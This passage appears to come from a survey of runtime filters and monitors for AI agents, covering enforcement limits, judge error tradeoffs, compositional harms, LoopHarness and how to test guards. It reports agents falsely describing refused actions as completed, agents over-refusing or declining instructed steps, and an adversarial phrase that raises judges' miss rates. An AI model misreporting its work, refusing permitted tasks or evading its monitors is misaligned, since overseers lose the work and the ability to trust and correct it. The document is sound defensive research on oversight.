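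A deadline such as "nobody waits longer than 60 seconds" has a definite moment of violation, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

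Schneider also shows that a monitor cannot exactly enforce the rule that a program must not leak a secret. Whether a message leaks the secret depends on how the message would have differed if the secret had been different, which cannot be determined from a single run. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding messages after the program reads a certain file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

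A filter that only blocks tool calls cannot ensure that the agent takes a needed action, such as paying an invoice or making a backup. A fallback policy can act in such cases, but most filters on tool calls do not have one.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents on projects with up to 18 steps. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and wanted others redone. A run succeeded only if the agent did everything that was requested and due, as many times as requested, and nothing else. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning succeeded in 38% of runs when it had only the transcript and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. Success rose to 84% with an explicit instruction at each turn, and to 98% when a gate also refused wrong actions.

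Most of the failures that remained with the gate in place were omissions. Zhang and colleagues counted 68 of them across ten experiments with this model. In 17 cases the agent declined a step it had been told to do, and in 16 it submitted the wrong code or order number. In the other 35, the gate's record wrongly marked the step as blocked. So the classical limit explains only about half of the omissions, and a more accurate gate would have avoided the rest.

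Refusals can also lead an agent to report work it has not done. With a smaller model, the agent described 70 of 86 refused actions as completed, because the gate sent the refusal notice only on the next turn. Sending the notice in the same turn eliminated the problem.

The gate relies on a language model to match each request to a step of the project. When another model reworded the requests, this matching failed about 2% of the time, or roughly once per 44-turn run. These errors lowered the gate's success rate from 100% to 78%, while agents with only a checklist did about as well as before.

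### How a fallible judge trades misses for false blocks

For the rule on personal data, suppose the judge gives each email a risk score and the filter blocks scores above a threshold. In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution around 0 and those of violations one around 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each threshold then gives one of these combinations of misses and false blocks:

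| Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.25% | 62% |

The last row shows what a run of 20 actions may require. With a miss rate of 0.25% per action, the chance of any miss in the run stays below 5%, even if all 20 actions are violations.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other rule based on the same score can improve on these figures without more information. Ray tested whether more information helps, using 123 pairs of identical tool calls in which the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the call would have to guess which version was unauthorised. When the judges were also given the source, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so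 in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108, so the added information helps only if the judge uses it.

Ray also tested 23 judges on 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, with thresholds set by conformal calibration. At a permitted miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because there were too few violations to justify any other threshold. At a permitted miss rate of 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. Ray gave the judges only the instructions, without the context that a filter would normally have.

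Deliberate rewording makes the trade worse. Let δ be the permitted chance of a harmful run, H the number of actions in the run, and η the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause by changing the text the judge reads. The guarantee then weakens from δ to δ + Hη. To restore it, the builder has to calibrate each action to a miss rate of

δ/H − η,

which is possible only if η is smaller than δ/H. For a single action and δ = 10%, the increase has to stay below 10 percentage points.

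Ray added the same 16-token phrase to all 35 attack goals. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. If the true increases are close to that size, no extra margin can maintain a 10% guarantee for those 8 judges.

The transfer limit and the revocation rule don't have this weakness, because they don't use the judge. A builder can sometimes replace a rule that relies on the judge with a stricter, exact one. For example, the filter could block every email to people who are not on the approved list. This would also block some harmless emails, but the filter would no longer have to recognise personal data.

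### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Error rates measured on recorded runs don't determine how a filter will perform, because the agent reacts to the filter. Ray proves this with an example of two agents that each make two proposals, and a judge that gives every proposal the same score. As an illustration, suppose that without a filter, 20% of each agent's first proposals are harmful and all of their second proposals are harmless.

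A filter that must not let any harm through has to block every first proposal, because the scores are all the same. The first agent then proposes something harmless, which the filter can permit. The second agent tries something new that is harmful half the time, so the filter has to block that too. On average, the filter blocks 0.8 harmless proposals per run with the first agent and 1.3 with the second. No analysis of the unfiltered runs could have revealed this difference.

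Ray then ran a real agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, on 949 AgentDojo cases with and without a filter:

| Judge in the filter | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B model, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B model, strict threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict filter stopped most attacks but blocked nearly four in five calls. It also lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3% in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a filter.

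A further set of runs allowed 389 of these cases to be compared one by one. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict filter, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking had diverted the agent into different attacks. This is plausible, but chance may explain some of these changes. On the same 389 cases, 45 attacks succeeded against the unfiltered agent in the original runs and 38 in the new ones, although the settings were the same. A case-by-case comparison of two unfiltered runs would have shown how many attacks change outcome by chance.

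Agents often respond to a refusal by making the same call again. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of guardrails verified with the proof checker Lean, five language models had 983 calls blocked when the guardrail only refused, and 719 when it also explained what was missing. With the explanation, the agents later met the requirement and completed 9.1% of the denied actions, up from 5.5%. The guard can also contribute to the repetition. Anand and colleagues describe a guard whose judge saw the calls that had run but not those it had blocked, so it kept giving the agent the same explanation.

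### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Schneider shows that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once. But a combination of permitted actions can still cause harm if no rule covers that combination. For example, one rule may let the agent read customer files and another may let it email a supplier, while no rule prevents it from sending the supplier customer data that the supplier should never receive.

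*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for such combinations among skills, add-ons that users install to extend what an agent can do. It checked 211,575 pairs of published skills that each looked safe alone, and flagged the 22% of pairs whose combined abilities matched at least one of ten forbidden patterns. Two language models and a human reviewer then assessed a sample and judged about 18% of the flagged matches to be real risks, so a filter that blocked every flagged pair would mostly block harmless ones.

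One remedy is to judge the session as a whole. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) merges the policies of all the tools in a session into one set of restrictions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks what data the agent has seen, which powers it has used and whether its actions can be undone, and computes the probability that the run will end in a violation.

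Harm can also build up over many sessions. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work unattended on a long series of tasks. The agent finds work in places such as issue trackers and message feeds, completes one item, saves notes and starts the next. The usual guards start each item with no record of the earlier ones. If a guard fails on 5% of items and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 50% after 14 items.

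Independence is a strong assumption, though, since a guard that blocks an attack once will probably block it again. In the paper's test on held-out tasks, attacks succeeded in 6.2% of 10-item runs and 6.2% of 20-item runs.

The paper's main theorem doesn't assume independence. Suppose a harmful series of tasks gives the guard exactly the same observations, with the same probabilities, as a harmless one. The guard's detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate, however capable it is, so catching 90% of the harmful series would mean raising an alarm on 90% of the harmless ones. A longer memory of those observations doesn't help. The guard needs other evidence, such as a record that someone has already rejected this request. The theorem is nearly true by definition, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a blank record does not by itself make the two series indistinguishable. Its practical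 use is to direct attention to the evidence the guard receives.

Their system, LoopHarness, surrounds an ordinary guard and keeps its records for the whole series. It checks where new work comes from, protects the agent's notes against tampering, reviews each result and limits the number of suspicious irreversible actions. It also keeps a risk score:

score = max(new risk, γ × previous score).

Normally γ is below 1, so old suspicions fade. After a definite rule violation, γ becomes 1 and the score never falls again. In one test, a warning set the score to 0.8, the filter blocked a sensitive action at scores of 0.5 or more, and γ was 0.7. After one quiet item a fading score was at 0.56, and after two it was at 0.39. The table gives the share of runs in which the harmful action went through:

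| Risk score | After 1 quiet item | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts again with each item | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fades | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Stays | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LoopHarness let 0.1% of 1,000 attacks of five kinds succeed, while the other guards let 88.4–97.6% succeed. In runs without an attack, the agent still completed 96.9% of the target tasks. These figures mainly show that the components do what their designers intended, because each kind of attack broke a rule that one component enforces, and the other guards did not keep most of the evidence. On the held-out tasks, where an ordinary guard had some chance of stopping the attacks, LoopHarness reduced the attack success rate from 6.2% to zero.

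Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions:

B + m − 1 + m/δ_M.

Here B is a fixed budget for suspicious actions, m is the most irreversible actions possible per item, and δ_M is the lowest probability that the reviewing step catches an unauthorised action the rules accept. With B = 3 and m = 2, the limit is 8 if δ_M = 0.5 and 44 if δ_M = 0.05, however many items the agent works on. The B + m − 1 part of the limit covers actions that fixed rules recognise as unauthorised and doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. The rest depends on δ_M, which the experiments did not measure directly.

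A score that never falls can also prevent the agent from finishing its tasks. When Wu and colleagues simulated an attacker who wanted only to trigger the permanent alarm, the agent did not complete all its tasks in any run. LoopHarness has no procedure for a person to clear the alarm. The results come from one set of models and one random seed.

Agents that share work have the same problem as a series of sessions. If five payment assistants each keep their own counter, together they can send one recipient five times the daily limit, so they need a shared counter. Wu and colleagues leave the case of agents delegating tasks to one another for future work.

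### A procedure for listing the gaps

A builder can look for these gaps before deploying the filter. The steps below use the email and payments assistant as an example.

1. List the harms. For each tool, write down everything it can change and what would go wrong if the agent failed to use it. Do the same for pairs of tools, then match every entry to a rule. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one. The assistant's three rules don't cover an unpaid bill, or many transfers to different recipients that together empty the account.
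2. Look for unseen states. Count the logged results for each combination of facts and tool type. Where there are none, Baheri and Wei's method assumes the worst listed result, but a neural filter still produces a score, so the builder has to decide whether to block the call or ask a person.
3. Vary the arguments. Take a harmless call and change one argument at a time, such as the recipient, the currency or an attachment. If a change would make the call harmful but the filter's input stays the same, the filter lacks that argument.
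4. Follow each action to its last effect. A subscription that starts today may overdraw the account in six months, and access granted in one session may last into the next. Compare these dates with the filter's horizon and with the moment its counters and records reset.
5. Record the tools. Note each tool's version, description and permissions, and repeat the earlier steps when any of them changes. Baheri and Wei's certificate survives a change of language model but not a change in how a tool behaves. A new tool also needs a check against every tool already installed.

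For each gap, the builder can add a rule or a missing fact, remove the tool, require a person's approval, or state that the guarantee excludes that harm.

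## Testing a filter and reading published results

A list of the gaps shows a builder which harms a filter doesn't cover. The builder also needs to measure how often the filter fails on the harms it does cover and how much useful work it prevents.

### Running the same cases with and without the filter

The basic test runs the agent on the same cases with and without the filter, with everything else unchanged. Even this simple test can go wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, was designed to run two conditions, each with and without a fixed gate on the agents' web requests. The script ran them only with the gate, so the results can't show what the gate changed.

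A filter may also detect a violation, explain it and block it, and a single comparison can't separate these effects. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses four settings instead:

- No checks run.
- The software records a violation but lets the call through.
- The agent receives the objection and gets up to two more attempts, after which its last attempt goes through anyway.
- The software blocks a call that still fails and ends the run.

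Recording a violation changes nothing for the agent, so any difference between the first two settings is chance.

The cases should come in pairs that differ in whether the rules permit the action. For the email assistant, one case might send personal data to someone on the approved list and its twin might send the same data to a stranger. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, built such twins for long tasks with tools. They sort runs into five outcomes:

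| Outcome | The action was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | Permitted | The agent finished the task without harm |
| Over-refusal | Permitted | The agent refused or left the work undone |
| Correct refusal | Prohibited | The action did not run |
| Unsafe completion | Prohibited | The action ran or caused the harm |
| Indeterminate | Either | A tool or the test software broke down |

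The verdict is based mainly on which calls ran and what they changed, because an agent's own report may be wrong. Without a filter, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe completion rate of 4% and an over-refusal rate of 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 12% and 11%. A test that counted only unsafe completions would miss Claude's higher over-refusal rate.

Halts need to be counted separately. For an agent that edits files, a halt can be a correct refusal or an over-refusal. For a car, the simulation has to continue after the halt until the car has stopped safely or crashed. *AgentGuard* (2026) ran Claude Code on the same 100 tasks 300 times with a guardrail and 300 times without it. Its overall measure counts a run as a success only if the agent handles the planted harmful step correctly, behaves normally throughout and finishes all the legitimate work that is still possible.

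The intervention rate is harder to interpret. Pandya and colleagues point out that a good filter has to intervene often when the agent is bad, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean the filter is faulty. Papers also measure the rate differently. Pandya and colleagues report the share of time steps in which the filter intervenes, while Baheri and Wei report the number of blocked proposals per 100 executed calls.

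Delay and false alarms can make even a safe filter unusable. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), RoboGuard increased the delay on safe tasks about 15-fold, and another guardrail increased it about 20-fold. The agent completed 61.9% of the safe tasks without a guardrail and 45.2% with one that had a false-alarm rate of 26.8%.

### What to compare the filter with

An elaborate filter should beat a short list of fixed rules. *NEXUS* (2026) tests this for a monitor that adds a learned risk score to such a list. On the paper's own synthetic benchmark of 128 cases, the monitor chose the right response (allow, block, ask for confirmation or ask for a revision) 27 percentage points more often than the rules alone. On R-Judge, an existing benchmark, its detection score was 0.861 out of 1, against 0.849 for the rules. On AgentHarm the two were equal. The learned score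 thus added much less on the benchmarks built by others.

The other comparison is with a strong model that has the same rules in its prompt and is told to be careful. Without this comparison, a builder may train a filter for a task that a general-purpose model already does equally well, as happened in ReGuard's shopping test.

The test should also include agents that were not used to build the filter. Pandya and colleagues tested one trained filter on three Llama models, but the filter was itself a Llama model. Baheri and Wei's test was more demanding because they built their shield from the logs of a scripted program and then tested it on language models.

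### How much a small test can show

ReGuard kept 7 of 8 shopping carts within budget, which is 87.5%. To see how uncertain that figure is, suppose the true success rate is p. The chance of at least 7 successes in 8 is then

8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸,

which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.47. At the other end, the chance of 7 or fewer successes falls to 2.5% at p = 0.997. The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, therefore runs from about 47% to 99.7%. ReGuard's untrained base model managed 5 of 8, or 62.5%, which is well inside it.

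The usual textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give an interval from 65% to 110%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for small tests and recommends the Wilson interval, here 53% to 98%, or a Bayesian one. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the formula depends.)

The calculation is simpler if a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the test.

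| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% | 740 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 1,050 | 0.29% | 29 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Baheri and Wei saw no harm in 150 shielded runs for each of seven controllers. The upper bound of 0.29% on the harm rate, from all 1,050 runs, applies to the average of the seven, including the scripted agent, which was harmless even without the shield. The unshielded 7B model did harm only when attacked, so only its 39 attacked runs tested the shield. For an operator who expects attacks, the relevant bound for that model is 7.4%.

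All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will meet in use. Neither is quite true here. Every attack was the same hidden instruction, and a model at temperature 0 tends to repeat itself, so 39 runs contain less information than 39 different attacks would. A real attacker also keeps looking for an attack that works instead of picking one at random. Under its own assumptions, the shield's certificate avoids this problem by covering the worst possible agent.

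### When a filter makes the agent more successful

Filters often reduce task performance somewhat, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu found a case where they improved it in *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026). They tested customer-service agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The agent's instructions include the airline's rules, but the tools don't enforce them. If the agent cancels a ticket that the rules don't allow it to cancel, the tool carries out the cancellation and reports no error. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

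Reddy and colleagues added four gates, which are short programs that read the database before a call changes it. They block forbidden cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. A blocked call returns a reason, and the agent can try something else. If a gate crashes, the call goes through, which is questionable for a safety filter.

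Each of the 50 tasks ran five times with the gates and five times without. To calculate the uncertainty, Reddy and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of a task together. This is better than treating the 250 runs in each condition as independent, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates | 95% interval for the gain |
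|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | 4.0 to 21.2 points |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% | 4.1 to 21.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 0.4 to 20.8 points |

The gates also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five runs from 8% to 26%. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence because nobody has repeated it and its interval almost reaches zero.

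The gates raised success because the benchmark scores the final state of the database, so a forbidden change makes the task a failure. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. The agents solved it in all 16 runs with the gates, but in at most one of 16 without them. Most of the overall gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. But agents don't always recover after being blocked. In another task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times.

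All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 blocks by the baggage gate were wrong. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain. Their removal test fits this poorly, because removing that gate from a five-gate version lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any of the other gates raised success by 3 to 6 points.

The approach did not help where the tools already reject forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, partly because of a bug in a gate. On a benchmark of function calls, the gate blocked nothing in 200 cases.

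Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well, and they wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on. Part of the gain may come from the reasons given with each refusal rather than from the blocking. The four settings described earlier could help determine whether it does.

### Common faults in published tests

Several of the results discussed so far look better than they are because of how the researchers measured them:

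| Fault | Published case | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's own classifier judges success | Miyaoka and Inoue's filter produced no non-positive texts, according to the score it enforces | Use a separate judge, or measure outcomes |
| Halting counts as safety | The Llama Guard-style classifier in Pandya and colleagues' driving test failed least because its alarm ended the simulation | Continue the run after the halt |
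| An average hides a loss | With the filter by Tran and colleagues, the average mathematics score of four models fell by 3.6 points, but one model's score fell from 24.9% to 13.0% | Report every model and task |
| The simulator matches the training conditions | ReGuard trained and drove around the same two fixed obstacles | Move the obstacles |
| The cases favour the filter | The gates of Reddy and colleagues gained 30.0 points on eight selected tasks and 12.4 on all 50 | Report the full benchmark |

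Reddy and colleagues published both figures and recommend the lower one. Without the full result, readers could not tell how much the selection mattered.

### The models tested and the models in use

Most of these tests used models that are small and old by the standards of December 2026. In the runs for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* in the autumn of 2026, the default model was Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The main filters in this field faced much weaker models:

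| Filter | Models it acted on | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 2024 |
| BarrierSteer | Llama 2, Qwen2, Gemma 2, Ministral | 1.5 to 9 billion | 2023–2024 |
| ReGuard, as a filter | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 to 8 billion | 2024 |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | Qwen2.5 | 1.5 to 7 billion | 2024 |
| Airline gates | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 | Not published | 2024–2025 |

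A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for a filter to correct, but it may also find more ways around the filter. The airline study gives a little evidence of the first effect. Its gates blocked something in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o mini and in 43 of 250 with GPT-5.2, yet they improved success nearly as much with GPT-5.2. That may not hold for agents two generations later.

Limited access to commercial models is part of the problem. BarrierSteer changes a model's hidden states, which companies do not expose for their commercial models, and Tran and colleagues leave larger models to future work. ReGuard and the log-based shield need only text or tool calls, so they could be tested on a current commercial agent, but no such test seems to have appeared yet.

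The closest results concern other kinds of filter. SafeHarness, the route checker for robot arms, greatly improved obstacle avoidance with GPT-6 Astra in a test that did include runs without the checker. The provider's own safety filter can complicate tests on a commercial model. *SayDo* (November 2026), a robot-control benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the provider's filter ended at least one of Claude Fable 5.2's turns in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes. In a separate part of the benchmark, where the model gave a single answer, the provider's filter often intervened on a task whose plan would have mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid. A tester therefore has to log which filter stopped each action, or the new filter will be credited with preventing harm that the provider's filter prevented.
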